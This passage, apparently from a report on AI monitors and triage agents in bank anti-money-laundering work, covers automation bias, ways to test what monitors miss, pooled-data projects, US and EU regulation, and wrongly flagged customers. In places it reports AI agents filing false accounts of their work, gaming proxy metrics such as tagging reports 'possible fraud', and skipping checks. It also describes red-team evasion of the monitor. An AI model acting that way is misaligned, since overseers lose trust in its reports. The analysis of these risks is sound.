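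The effort of correcting an AI system seems to be an important reason people accept its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. In a bank, agreeing to close an alert may take one click, while disagreeing starts hours of investigation.

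Experience makes people less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

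Other studies found much less deference. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while all four used experts doing work that fitted their jobs. Bank investigators are experts too, but they may read hundreds of alerts, nearly all of them innocent, so an investigator who approves every closure will almost always be right.

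According to *Trusting the Tool*, an AI's explanations can increase over-reliance, although they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice also reduces over-reliance. A bank could do this for a sample of alerts, but doing it for all of them would use up the time the agent was meant to save.

### The case for using agents

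People also close alerts wrongly when a deadline approaches, as the U.S. Bank analyst did with the account linked to Scott Tucker's brother. An agent doesn't get tired at the end of a shift, and a bank can use the same version in every branch. But if the agent misjudges one kind of alert, it will make the same mistake on every similar one, whereas one of a hundred human reviewers might notice the problem.

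Agents can also leave a much fuller trail than people do, because a bank can automatically store every record an agent retrieved, every draft and every failed check. An examiner could then see, for example, that the agent never opened the file on a foreign counterparty. Examiners should trust the agent's written reasons less than this log, given the false reports in Lee and colleagues' experiment. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026) adds that a model that interprets the policy it must follow can produce the right regulatory language without following the policy in substance.

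The strongest argument for letting agents close alerts is that banks can lack the staff to review them all. U.S. Bank left nearly all of its wire alerts unread in June 2013. An agent with the 75% recall that Torres and colleagues measured would miss a quarter of the suspicious alerts in such a backlog, instead of nearly all of them. Investigators would still need time to review the alerts it escalated.

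The same agent could do harm if the bank used it on alerts that its staff already read. It would improve detection there only if it missed fewer suspicious alerts than the staff did, and banks rarely know how many their staff miss. A bank can therefore gain the most at the least risk by first using agents on alerts that nobody would otherwise open and having them escalate the suspicious ones to people. Letting agents close alerts that people now review saves more money, but it requires much stronger evidence about what the agents miss.

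## Testing whether the monitor still serves the rule

To find out what its monitor and triage agent miss, a bank has to investigate activity they didn't pass on. Random samples are a good place to start because the bank doesn't have to guess what the missed laundering looks like. Planted cases, past crimes, staged attacks, a second model and feedback from the authorities can cover some of what the samples leave out.

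### Random samples of unflagged and closed activity

Suppose a monitor gave low scores to 50,000 groups of events last year. Investigators pick 400 of them at random, examine each one fully and find 12 that merit a SAR. That is 3%, so the monitor missed an estimated 1,500 groups.

The estimate is rough because it depends on only 12 finds. If *p* is the share found, *n* the size of the sample and *z* = 1.96, a common formula called the Wilson interval gives a 95% range of

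[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Here the range is 1.7% to 5.2%, or roughly 860 to 2,590 missed groups. A sample four times as large with the same share of suspicious groups would narrow it to about 1,140 to 1,980. Even if the 400 groups contained nothing suspicious, the monitor could have missed up to about 370 groups.

The sample also gives an estimate of recall. If the bank filed SARs on 1,000 groups that the monitor flagged, the monitor caught 1,000 of about 2,500, or 40%, with a range of 28% to 54%.

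A random sample is likely to miss rare patterns, however serious they are. If a serious pattern occurs once in 5,000 groups, there are about ten examples among the 50,000. The chance that a sample of 400 groups contains at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)⁴⁰⁰, or about 8%. For a 95% chance, investigators would have to open about 13,000 groups.

A bank is more likely to find missed activity if it samples more heavily where it expects that activity, as long as it weights the results. Suppose investigators take 200 groups from the 5,000 nearest the threshold and find 20 that merit a SAR, then take 200 from the other 45,000 and find two. Scaling each result to the size of its layer gives estimates of 500 missed groups near the threshold and 450 farther below it. The lower layer therefore holds almost half of the estimated missed groups, even though it produced only two of the 22 finds.

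Many banks test only the upper layer, lowering each threshold by perhaps 10%. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, argues in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* (2024) that such small changes are unlikely to improve detection much. That seems too dismissive, given how many SARs U.S. Bank found just below its limits. But a test near the threshold can't find activity that the model scored far too low.

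Sampling also works for alerts that a triage agent closed. In the previous section's example, 100 of the 9,000 alerts the hasty agent closed were suspicious, compared with 20 of the 8,000 the cautious agent closed. A random sample of 1,000 closed alerts from each agent would contain about 11 suspicious ones for the hasty agent and two or three for the cautious one. A sample of that size is usually enough to tell the agents apart, but a sample of 100 is not.

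All these figures depend on the investigators' judgement. If they wrongly recommend a SAR on 1% of innocent groups, about four of the 12 SAR recommendations in the first sample are mistakes. They may also look less carefully at groups they know the monitor did not flag. A bank can reduce these errors by mixing the sampled groups, unmarked, with ordinary alerts and having a second investigator repeat some of the work.

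### Planted test cases

A bank can plant fictitious laundering cases in a copy of its payment data and see how far each one gets. If it plants 40, the monitor might flag 30, the triage agent might escalate 24 of those, and investigators might recommend filing a suspicious activity report on 21. The bank would then know that most of the missed cases were lost at the first step. It can also plant ten examples of a serious laundering pattern that a random sample would probably miss.

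A monitor that catches 30 of 40 planted cases may not catch 75% of real laundering, because the bank chose the mix of planted cases and nobody knows the real mix.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has built a dataset of planted cases for firms that develop monitoring tools, which Gosland, Mueller and colleagues describe in *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering Project Report* (2026). The project team generated synthetic data from anonymised banking data, adding random noise to protect privacy, and embedded laundering patterns designed by experts. The patterns include structuring, rapid movement through several accounts, and money that returns to its starting point through intermediaries. The team also varied how each pattern appears. The dataset is useful as a test because standard detection methods found some patterns easily and others with difficulty.

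The data have flaws that a monitor could learn to exploit. Some synthetic customers have unusually many accounts, and the team couldn't always tell whether an odd pattern came from the planted laundering or from the privacy protection. The generator also creates each payment independently, so it has difficulty reproducing behaviour that unfolds over time. The experts could plant only known typologies, and Gosland and colleagues warn that firms may tune their systems to these without getting better at detecting anything else.

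### Replaying confirmed crimes

Convictions and police orders provide real cases. To replay a case, the bank restores the payments and the customer file as they stood at the time, runs the current monitor on them month by month, and records when it first flags the customer. If the monitor flags 16 of 20 convicted launderers, but only six before the money left the bank, its 80% recall overstates its usefulness.

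The bank must keep the replayed cases out of the training data, or it will only be testing whether the model memorized them. Because convictions are rare and come late, the Wolfsberg Group suggests also looking at suspicious activity reports (SARs) that began outside automated monitoring, such as with a referral from branch staff. The bank already has these reports, and they show what the monitoring missed.

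Replaying past cases can reveal that a monitor has lost an ability. It provides little evidence about how the monitor handles current laundering methods, and it can't include crimes that nobody has discovered.

### Attack by an independent team

A staged attack tests how well the monitor detects someone who adapts to it. The bank might ask an independent team to move $1 million through a test copy of its systems without triggering a SAR. The team can play an outsider who sees only which accounts the bank freezes, or a corrupt employee who knows the thresholds. It can also give the triage agent false invoices and misleading customer replies, which a test on payment data alone would leave out.

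The most useful result is how much effort the team needed to evade the monitor. If evasion took three days last year and five weeks this year, it has become harder, even though the team succeeded both times. Success proves that the monitor has a weakness, but not that launderers use it. If the team fails, that shows little unless the team was skilled and had enough time. The team should also try methods that were not part of the monitor's adversarial training, because the Go programs that had learned to beat familiar attackers still lost to new ones.

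The HKMA expects Hong Kong banks to run scenario tests on their AI every year, but it doesn't specify that an independent team should try to evade the monitor.

### Comparison with a second model

A bank can run a second model, often called a challenger, on the same customers and investigate the ones the two models disagree about. This usually finds missed cases with less work than a random sample. The Wolfsberg Group recommends testing entirely new models this way on activity below the current threshold.

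One bank in the HKMA's report made such a comparison while looking for shell companies and money mules. A learned model rated 42% of customers as high risk where the old rules had rated them as medium. The bank escalated 70% of these customers for investigation and ended its relationship with 40% over financial crime concerns. This is good evidence that the rules had missed something, although ending a relationship doesn't prove that the customer laundered money. The bank would also need to check customers whom the rules rated as high risk but the new model didn't.

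The overlap between two models can help estimate what both miss. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. If one model finds 300 suspicious groups, the other finds 240, and 120 appear in both lists, the estimated total is

300 × 240 / 120 = 600.

Together the models found 420 different groups out of an estimated 600, so they missed about 180. But this estimate assumes that the second model is no more likely to catch a group the first model caught than one it missed. If there are another 200 suspicious groups that neither model can detect, the overlap and the estimate stay the same, but the true total is 800. Two models trained on the same past SARs will often miss the same kinds of groups because of selective labels. The second model is a better test if it is trained on other labels or uses different data.

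### What pooled data can find

Payments at other banks are an obvious source of different data. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, has tested how useful such data is in two projects using synthetic payments.

The BIS Innovation Hub completed the first phase of the earlier project, Aurora, in 2023. According to Östman and colleagues, Aurora's data cover two months of payments among 29 institutions in six countries. The project compared fixed rules and four machine-learning models, using three views of the data: one institution, one country, and all six countries together.

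Fixed rules applied within one institution found at most 25% of the launderers. Learned models limited to the same data found more than twice as many. A graph neural network with data on cross-border payments did best, finding about 80%. Better methods therefore explain much of the improvement over the rules, and wider data explain the rest.

Privacy protection reduced the gain somewhat. The researchers had hoped to analyse fully encrypted data, but the files became too large, so they encrypted identities and added random noise to the payment data. With this protection, pooling data within each country found about 60% of launderers, and pooling it across borders found about 75%. When countries kept their data at home and shared only updates to a common model, they found about 70%. Aurora's designers assumed that laundering patterns stay the same over time, so these figures don't show what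 would happen once launderers adapted to pooled monitoring.

The later project, Hertha, was a collaboration with the Bank of England to examine how much the operator of a payment system could add to what banks already see. According to the BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*, the team simulated 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, 308 million transactions over a year, and 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types.

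The banks' models could use everything the banks knew about their own customers. The payment system's model used data on payments between all the banks, but only their time, amount, purpose and coded account identifiers. The team trained the models on seven of the ten types in the first nine months, then tested them on the last three months and also on the three types it had held back. Each model flagged the 1% of accounts with the highest scores. In another setup, the banks' models also received the payment system's score as an input.

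| Share of illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks with the payment system's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types seen in training | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |

Overall, the extra score raised the share found by only five percentage points. It helped more with new types of scheme and with schemes that spread money over many accounts at different banks, and less with those that used few accounts and mixed cash with other payments, much of which doesn't appear in the payment system.

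One of the three new types had the same network pattern as a type in the training data, and another shared a warning sign, large cash deposits. This overlap may be why models trained on the other types did fairly well. When the payment system's model searched for unusual accounts without past examples to learn from, it found just 5% of the accounts in the new types. The simulation also left out business accounts, so it provides little evidence about payments between companies.

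A bank could use a network-level score to test its monitor, even if it didn't use the score for live monitoring. If the payment system flags an account that the bank's monitor didn't, and investigators find the account suspicious, the bank has found a case its monitor missed. This test may weaken over time, though. The BIS Innovation Hub wants banks to report the results of their investigations so that the payment system can retrain its model. If those results become the model's main labels, it will gradually pick up the banks' blind spots.

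### Feedback from the authorities

The Wolfsberg Group considers direct feedback from the authorities the best indicator of whether a suspicious activity report is useful. No other test measures as directly whether the monitor serves the rule's purpose. But feedback is rare, and it covers only reports that the bank filed. When there is no feedback, the Wolfsberg Group suggests considering how complex the investigation was, whether it uncovered a network, and whether it concerned a priority crime. These are also proxies, and an agent that drafts reports could learn to make a simple case look complex.

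Police requests can also help reveal misses. When the police order a bank to hand over a customer's records, the bank can check whether its monitor had already flagged that customer. If the share of these customers it had already flagged falls from 40% to 25% over a year, the monitor may be getting worse, or the police may now be investigating crimes that are harder for a bank to detect.

### When a test becomes a target

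A bank can spoil a test by using it to choose a monitor, even if it never trains the monitor on the test cases. Suppose a bank tries 20 versions of a monitor on the same 50 planted cases, and each version would catch 60% of laundering of those kinds. If the versions make independent mistakes, the best one will catch about 73% of the planted cases by luck. The bank then adopts that version and expects it to catch 73% of such laundering, but it catches 60%. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. If developers also add the missed cases to the training data, the score on those 50 cases can approach 100% while the monitor barely improves at catching other laundering.

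The testers can slow this process by keeping the cases from the developers and the software vendor and reporting only how many of each type the monitor missed. But after a few rounds, the developers know from these totals which types to expect.

Replacing some of the test cases each time, perhaps a third, also helps. It makes tuning to the test visible, since a monitor that catches 90% of the old cases but only 60% of equally difficult new ones has probably adapted to the test. The testers should occasionally bring back some retired cases to check that the monitor still catches them.

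The testers also must not answer to the people who build the monitor or pay for investigations. Otherwise a bank can stop a test that finds more than its staff can handle, as U.S. Bank did.

Random sampling is the hardest test to tune a monitor for, because each sample contains new cases whose answers nobody knows in advance. A bank can still make the test useless by giving investigators too little time to find anything.

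### Warning signs of proxy drift

Between tests, managers can watch for signs of drift, though each sign can also have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | How drift could cause it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| SAR yield rises while SARs cover fewer typologies | The monitor no longer flags activity that investigators find hard to confirm | The bank closed a product that launderers had used in other ways |
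| Alerts fall although customers and payments haven't changed | Scores or thresholds have shifted to fit the workload | New data explain payments that used to look odd |
| Decisions on complex alerts become much faster | The agent skips checks | The agent now receives records that staff used to request by hand |
| More SARs begin with staff or the police and fewer with the monitor | The monitor misses more | Better-trained staff notice more |
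| Yield falls just below the threshold but rises among the lowest scores | The model gives very low scores to activity it has learned to avoid | Chance, because both samples are small |

A bank can measure the range of typologies in its SARs by calculating the effective number of typologies, 1/Σ*s*ᵢ², where *s*ᵢ is the share of SARs that concern typology *i*. Four typologies with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 3.3. If the shares change to 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%, the number falls to 1.5. If SAR yield rose from 10% to 15% over the same period, the bank should find out why the shares of the other three typologies fell before it treats the higher yield as an improvement.

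Banks can also narrow their monitoring deliberately. The Wolfsberg Group wants them to concentrate on risks they have observed, and criticises them for continuing to monitor for patterns that lead to few or no escalations. Dropping those patterns would free investigators for better work. But a pattern may lead to few escalations because investigators are unfamiliar with it, so a bank should have specialists examine a sample of the alerts before it stops monitoring for that pattern.

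### Current guidance on validation

In April 2026, the three US federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on testing models and a 2021 statement about models used against money laundering. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), reviewers validate a model by examining its design and assumptions, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and continuing to monitor its performance as customers, products and markets change. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from objective experts with enough independence and influence to get the model changed, but it doesn't mention staged attacks.

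A bank could compare outputs with outcomes only for the alerts it investigated, and so learn nothing about the laundering it missed. The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". Missed laundering may cost a bank nothing until a regulator notices, so a bank could manage model risk in this sense without serving the rule's purpose.

The guidance covers learned scoring models but excludes simple fixed rules and generative or agentic AI, so it leaves out the oldest monitoring systems and the newest triage agents. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, far larger than Community Federal Savings Bank. They say they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators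 planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Authority was still developing its rules in June 2026, when it opened a consultation on draft guidelines for monitoring customers, including their transactions (AMLA, 2026).

The Wolfsberg Group's advice is more specific to laundering. *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* (2025) recommends judging a new system by its precision, its recall on known cases, its coverage of priority crimes and the quality of the resulting suspicious activity reports (SARs). The new system doesn't have to find everything the old one did, but the bank should check the quality of the SARs it would lose by switching.

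The group also regards running the old and new systems side by side as outdated, and prefers tests on historical data. These tests are cheaper, but they can't show how launderers will respond to the new system. After Aurora, by contrast, the BIS Innovation Hub called for long pilots of pooled monitoring alongside existing systems.

Banks also complain that several internal teams check the same model, so a new one takes months to introduce instead of weeks. The Wolfsberg Group proposes that one team test the model's statistics, another check that it follows the bank's policies, and auditors look for gaps in the whole system. This division of work seems sensible because launderers benefit from the delay, although the group's members would also save money.

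Its proposal for models that a bank extends to other countries is riskier. The bank would fully validate the original and then test only what differs in each new version, such as the data feed. Zheng and colleagues found that payment amounts differ so much between countries that scaling them separately for each country made most models miss more laundering. A bank that moves a model abroad should therefore also investigate a random sample of what the model doesn't flag there.

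## What regulators reward and who bears the errors

Sampling showed U.S. Bank and Merrill Lynch that they were missing suspicious activity, yet both kept their limits for years. A bank is more likely to act on such results if ignoring them costs more than hiring investigators, and regulators largely set that cost. Their fines and praise therefore shape a monitor's objective, even if no engineer writes them into the code. If examiners criticise late reports, for example, managers have a reason to reward a triage agent for speed.

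### The US proposals of 2026

In April 2026, FinCEN and three federal regulators, including the OCC, proposed new rules for banks' anti-laundering programmes. A programme is everything a bank does to detect and report laundering, from monitoring and staff training to independent tests. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), banks would have to build FinCEN's priorities into their risk assessments and focus on higher-risk customers and activities.

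The April proposal distinguishes between establishing a programme and operating it. A bank establishes a programme by assessing its risks and designing controls to match, and operates it by applying those controls every day. If the design is sound, regulators would generally penalise only "significant or systemic" failures in operation, not "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. Regulators would also give a bank credit for sending the authorities useful information and for using AI.

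Neither proposal was final in late October 2026, when Morrison Foerster described both as proposed rules.

The line between design and operation suits fixed rules better than learned models. A bank that retrains its monitor every month is arguably redesigning it each time. If examiners approve the original design and then tolerate small operating failures, they may eventually accept a monitor they would never have approved. Proxy drift is especially likely to escape notice because it can consist of many changes that each look immaterial.

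In another respect the standard could be stricter on AI than on people. A human reviewer who misreads one trade invoice has made an isolated mistake, but an AI agent tends to repeat its mistakes on similar alerts, which could count as a systemic failure.

### Would rewarding effectiveness stop proxy drift?

Supporters think regulators caused much of the drift. In June 2026, two Republican members of Congress, French Hill and Warren Davidson, urged FinCEN to finish its rule. In their letter, described in Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026), they cite an estimated compliance cost of $59 billion a year and blame enforcement for "tens of millions of low-value filings". They argue that banks spend their money on avoiding blame because agencies punish failures that matter little to law enforcement.

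This is close to Takáts's model, in which fear of fines leads banks to report too much. If regulators stopped punishing trivial omissions, banks would have less reason to file on weak suspicions. Hill and Davidson also want FinCEN to say which suspicious activity reports it does not need. That would give banks the labels for useless reports that they now lack.

They are less convincing when they complain that regulators have discouraged the use of AI, sometimes by requiring "parallel processes" that remove the commercial reason for adopting it. Running two systems is expensive, but a bank that runs only the new one still has to find out what it misses.

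Critics fear that the proposals would weaken enforcement. *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) describes a debate over whether they will produce "smarter or weaker supervision". The 2026 penalties give no sign that enforcement has already collapsed. FinCEN fined the broker Canaccord Genuity $80 million in March (Gibson Dunn, *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026*, 2026). It then fined UBS Financial Services $125 million in August and Bank of America $1.2 billion in October. But these cases concern past conduct, and failures this large would probably also count as significant or systemic under the new standard.

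The greater risk is that regulators will stop correcting problems while they are small. The UBS case shows what can happen when a known fault isn't fixed. The firm paid $14.5 million in an earlier FinCEN case, and the 2018 consent order in that case identified weaknesses in its automated monitoring. According to Troutman, a law firm, UBS failed to fix them, and more than 50,000 foreign-currency wires worth over $10 billion went unmonitored. In future, an examiner who finds a similar gap affecting a few hundred wires may have to decide whether it is too minor to pursue.

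Even if regulators remain strict, they need a way to tell whether a bank's monitoring is effective. The most direct measure is whether the authorities use the bank's reports, but more than half of all filers submitted fewer than ten SARs in 2019, too few to judge them this way. Suppose a bank files nine a year and each has a 4% chance of prompting an inquiry, which was the median rate among the large banks that kept records. The chance of no inquiries that year is 0.96⁹, or 69%. If the bank doubled the rate to 8%, it would still have a 47% chance of receiving none. An examiner would need many years of data to tell the better bank from the worse one.

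Supervisors who want demonstrable outputs are therefore likely to settle for something easier to count, such as the share of SARs that concern a national priority. Suppose a bank files 1,000 SARs, 300 of which mention a priority such as fraud. If its drafting agent learns to add "possible fraud" to another 300, the share doubles from 30% to 60% without making any report more useful.

Dollar totals have a similar problem. In September 2026 FinCEN used 33,904 reports to link about $12.7 billion of suspicious activity to cryptocurrency investment scams. This is a real use of the reports, and banks may well cite their contributions to it. But the total measures how much activity looked suspicious, so a bank could increase its contribution by including more of a customer's ordinary payments in each report.

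A bank could earn regulatory credit for using AI by buying a triage agent, whether or not the agent finds more laundering than the staff it replaces. If regulators want to give this credit, they should ask banks for results from checks of activity the agent closed or never reviewed.

Rewarding effectiveness also does little if a bank can avoid learning that its monitor is ineffective. Suppose the monitor misses one kind of laundering. The bank could discover this by sampling, at a cost of $2 million, and repairing the monitor and filing late reports would cost another $10 million. If the bank doesn't look, it pays nothing unless examiners find and penalise the failure, in which case the fine and repairs cost $60 million. These figures are invented.

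| What regulators do | Chance of a penalty if the bank doesn't look | Expected cost of not looking | Cost of looking and repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise every failure they find | 10% | $6 million | $12 million |
| Penalise half of the failures they find | 5% | $3 million | $12 million |
| Also check for sampling and penalise banks that don't do it | 25% | $15 million | $12 million |

A bank that considers only its own costs will look for the problem only in the last case. Lighter penalties could encourage testing by reassuring banks that a few missed reports won't count against them. But even with that assurance, the bank in the example would save money by not looking.

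Regulators already reward firms in some cases for honesty and for fixing their failures. When the SEC settled with Merrill, it took into account the firm's cooperation and the overdue reports it eventually filed. In July 2026, New York's financial regulator obtained $50 million from Swedbank for withholding information, not for its money-laundering controls. Penalties like these are harder to avoid by improving a count. They work best if banks must also test for suspicious activity they miss, because otherwise a bank can avoid having any findings to withhold by not looking.

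### What the FATF found in the United States

International assessors have moved in the same direction as the US proposals. FATF (2026) announced in February that its new round of evaluations would put more emphasis on countries' results. It published its evaluation of the United States on 1 December.

The fullest summary of the FATF's evaluation of the US is an opinion piece, Pycraft (2026), in *FATF US evaluation 2026*. The assessors rated US measures as highly or substantially effective on nine of eleven outcomes. They counted financial intelligence, which includes the authorities' use of reports, and supervision of the core financial sector among the strengths. They gave the lowest rating to both transparency about who owns companies and supervision outside the financial sector, where lawyers, accountants and estate agents have no comprehensive anti-laundering duties.

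The US Treasury presented the report as recognition of an effective system, while Appel (2026), in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*, wrote that the country was falling short. Both can cite findings from the report, which calls the system "mature and highly capable" but also identifies material deficiencies.

The good rating for supervision is weak evidence that any particular bank's monitor works. The assessors visited in March 2026, seven months before the Bank of America penalties. The OCC then found that the bank, the country's second largest, had failed to monitor trillions of dollars in transactions properly, according to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty*. The case can be used to argue that supervision works or that it doesn't, because examiners uncovered problems that the bank's own auditors had missed, but the violations had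 lasted more than seven years. The visit also came before the April proposal, so the evaluation can't show whether a focus on serious failures would improve results.

The poor rating for ownership matters to monitoring because a payment between two companies can look normal until someone learns that the same person owns both. The government originally planned to collect ownership information from 32 million companies. It then exempted domestic companies, and the assessors now expect about 11,667 foreign companies a year to report. A bank's monitor therefore has to rely largely on the ownership information the bank collects. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a November proposal that would change how often banks collect this information.

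Weak supervision outside banking also lets launderers get around a bank's monitor, for example by using a lawyer or buying property to hide where the money came from.

### Customers flagged by mistake

Most people whose payments trigger an alert never know, because a reviewer closes the alert and nothing happens to the account. But an investigation can delay a payment, and a bank that still has suspicions may close the account. A small business whose account is closed can miss payroll and lose suppliers while it looks for another bank.

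A monitor can distribute these mistakes unequally even if it catches launderers equally well in every group. Suppose 10,000 of a bank's 100,000 customers regularly send money to family abroad, and one in 1,000 customers launders money, both among these senders and among everyone else. The monitor catches 90% of the launderers in both groups, but it flags 6% of honest senders and only 2% of other honest customers because it treats overseas transfers as unusual.

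| | Send money to family abroad | Other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Launderers flagged | 9 of 10 | 81 of 90 |
| Honest customers flagged | 599 | 1,798 |
| Precision | 1.5% | 4.3% |

A tenth of the customers send money abroad, but they account for a quarter of the false positives. Although the bank hasn't used anyone's nationality or religion, migrants from a few countries will bear much of the burden of these errors. Removing the destination country from the data may not solve this, because the currency, the payment service or the timing of transfers can often reveal the country.

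There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. In 2023, the Institute for Social Policy and Understanding, which studies American Muslims, published a survey called *Banking While Muslim*. About one in four Muslims reported problems with banks, roughly twice the share among the general public. The survey relies on people's own accounts, so it can't show how many of the problems came from monitoring software, or whether the customers would have had them anyway because of the kinds of payments they made.

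Regulators' expectations make some unequal treatment of customers likely. The SEC's list of suspicious activity that Merrill should have reported includes transfers to or from "designated high-risk geographical locations". FinCEN's case against UBS involved poor checks on high-risk customers with ties to Russia and Latin America. These concerns are reasonable in those cases, but a bank that fears another penalty may extend them to every customer with similar ties.

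Reporting rules also vary by location within the United States. In September 2026 FinCEN renewed an order requiring money services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000. The order now applies to particular zip codes, so a $2,000 cash transfer can require a report in one zip code but not in the next. If a model treats earlier reports as a sign of risk, it could learn to rate people as riskier because of where they live.

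The November proposal on company owners also concerns their immigration status. If banks record that status in their customer files, a monitor could use it directly unless the bank excludes it from the model. But a bank that doesn't record its customers' religion can't calculate a table like the one above for Muslims and non-Muslims, so it may treat the two groups unequally without knowing.

### Why these costs rarely reach the monitor

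A bank risks a fine for failing to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), but usually nothing for filing one on an innocent customer. US law generally bars customers from suing a bank for filing a SAR. When a bank closes a customer's account, it loses some revenue, which may be small if the balance is low. The customer bears the rest of the loss, which the bank's data don't include.

Including it would change the threshold. In the earlier calculation, a report was worth 20 times the cost of an investigation, so the bank investigated alerts with at least a 5% chance of leading to a report. Let *h* be the average harm to an innocent customer from being investigated. An investigation is then worthwhile only if

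*p* > (*c* + *h*)/(*v* + *h*),

where *p* is the chance of a report, *c* the cost of an investigation and *v* the value of a report. Suppose one in 50 innocent customers suffers harm equal to the cost of 50 investigations, and the others suffer none. The average harm equals the cost of one investigation, so the threshold rises to 2/21, or 9.5%. Alerts with probabilities between 5% and 9.5% are worth investigating for the bank but not for society.

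Instead of raising the threshold, the bank could reduce *h* by asking customers for an explanation before it blocks a payment, or by requiring stronger evidence to close an account than to file a report. It could then keep looking for laundering at the lower threshold.

Political pressure has begun to give banks some reason to fear closing accounts as well as keeping them open. Gibson Dunn reports that federal prosecutors have subpoenaed banks for the names of people they allegedly "debanked" (refused or dropped as customers) and their reasons for doing so. The government is reportedly considering whether the banks broke the law. But prosecutors who start from complaints will hear more from well-connected customers than from those who don't know where to complain.

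### What a customer can learn or contest

Banks often give little explanation because they must not reveal that a SAR exists. On 2 September 2026, FinCEN and the federal bank regulators said in a joint statement that this duty is narrower than many banks may have assumed. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank can discuss the underlying facts, transactions and documents. It can also tell a customer that a delay or closure may relate to suspected fraud, and ask about a payment's purpose or the source of the money.

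The bank could therefore tell the furniture importer that repeated cash deposits had led it to delay a transfer, and ask for sales records. If the importer produced receipts from weekend markets, the bank could correct its customer file and release the money. It would also have a better label for training its monitor than a hurried reviewer's guess.

The statement did not change the law. It clarifies what banks may say but gives customers no right to an explanation or an appeal. Banks also have good reason for some caution, because a question that lets an honest importer clear up a misunderstanding would also reveal to a launderer which deposits looked odd. The launderer could then deposit money differently next time or forge receipts.

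The timing of a question can also reveal too much. If a bank asks about the source of funds only after filing a SAR, anyone who knows the bank's routine can infer the SAR from the question. The bank can avoid this by asking before anyone decides whether to file. A bank that uses agents to write to customers should also keep SAR records out of those agents' reach so that they can't disclose them.

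The European Union gives customers stronger rights. Its Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, adopted in 2024 and due to apply from July 2027, allows banks to make decisions with automated systems, including AI, on three conditions:

- the system may use only data that the bank collected under the regulation's customer checks;
- a person must meaningfully intervene in any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or to change how closely the bank checks them;
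- the customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except where it concerns a report of suspicion.

In Europe, the importer could demand to know why the account was closed, while in the United States the bank may choose whether to explain. The importer could not find out about a suspicion report in either place.

The European conditions mainly protect people from being wrongly treated as criminals. They don't require a person to review an agent's decision to close an alert, unless that decision also changes how the bank treats the customer. A triage agent could therefore wrongly close thousands of alerts without any customer complaining. The US proposals instead encourage banks to produce useful intelligence, but the features described above add no protection for people a monitor wrongly flags.

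"Meaningful" intervention is also hard to guarantee. A reviewer who approves 200 account closures a day may add little to the model's decision, as research on automation bias suggests. The right to challenge helps because it gives the bank evidence from outside its own system. The new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which will directly supervise about 40 high-risk financial firms from 2028, could check how often challenges succeed and whether some customer groups win them more often. A high success rate for one group would suggest that the monitor misjudges that group, although people who expect to lose may never complain.

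### Who answers for an agent's decision

Under US law, a firm that outsources monitoring still has the duty to report. Merrill relied on a system run by its parent company, Bank of America, to help it meet that duty, and the SEC held that Merrill "retained all responsibility" for complying. The same reasoning should apply to a bank that rents a triage agent from a vendor. The bank might recover some of its losses under the contract, but it would still have to answer to the regulator.

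The order settled a case about a scoring threshold, and Merrill did not admit the findings, so no court has tested how far the principle extends to agents. But an agent's independence is unlikely to help the bank, because the agent has no legal duty of its own, and the bank chose to use it, set its instructions and decided which closed alerts to check.

A bank can also face a penalty when nobody meant to break the law. FinCEN's Bank of America order states that, in a civil case, the government has to prove only reckless disregard or wilful blindness to show that a violation of the Bank Secrecy Act was wilful. The SEC applied a similarly broad test to Merrill, requiring only that the firm knew what it was doing. Managers who know from samples that their agent closes suspicious alerts, or who avoid taking samples, will therefore find it hard to blame the agent.

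Individuals can be liable too. In 2020 FinCEN fined U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer, Michael LaFontaine, $450,000 for his part in the bank's failures, including the alert caps. AI could make such cases harder to bring, because a bank may be unable to name anyone who approved a threshold that its model changes every month. The bank can avoid this by requiring a named person to sign off on each new version of the model, its reward and its test results.

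That person must be able to understand what they are signing. The OCC found that Bank of America's Bank Secrecy Act officer and staff lacked sufficient skills. A bank that replaces experienced investigators with agents saves money partly by employing fewer people who can recognise laundering. After a few years, it may have no one who can tell whether the agent is right, including the person held responsible for it.
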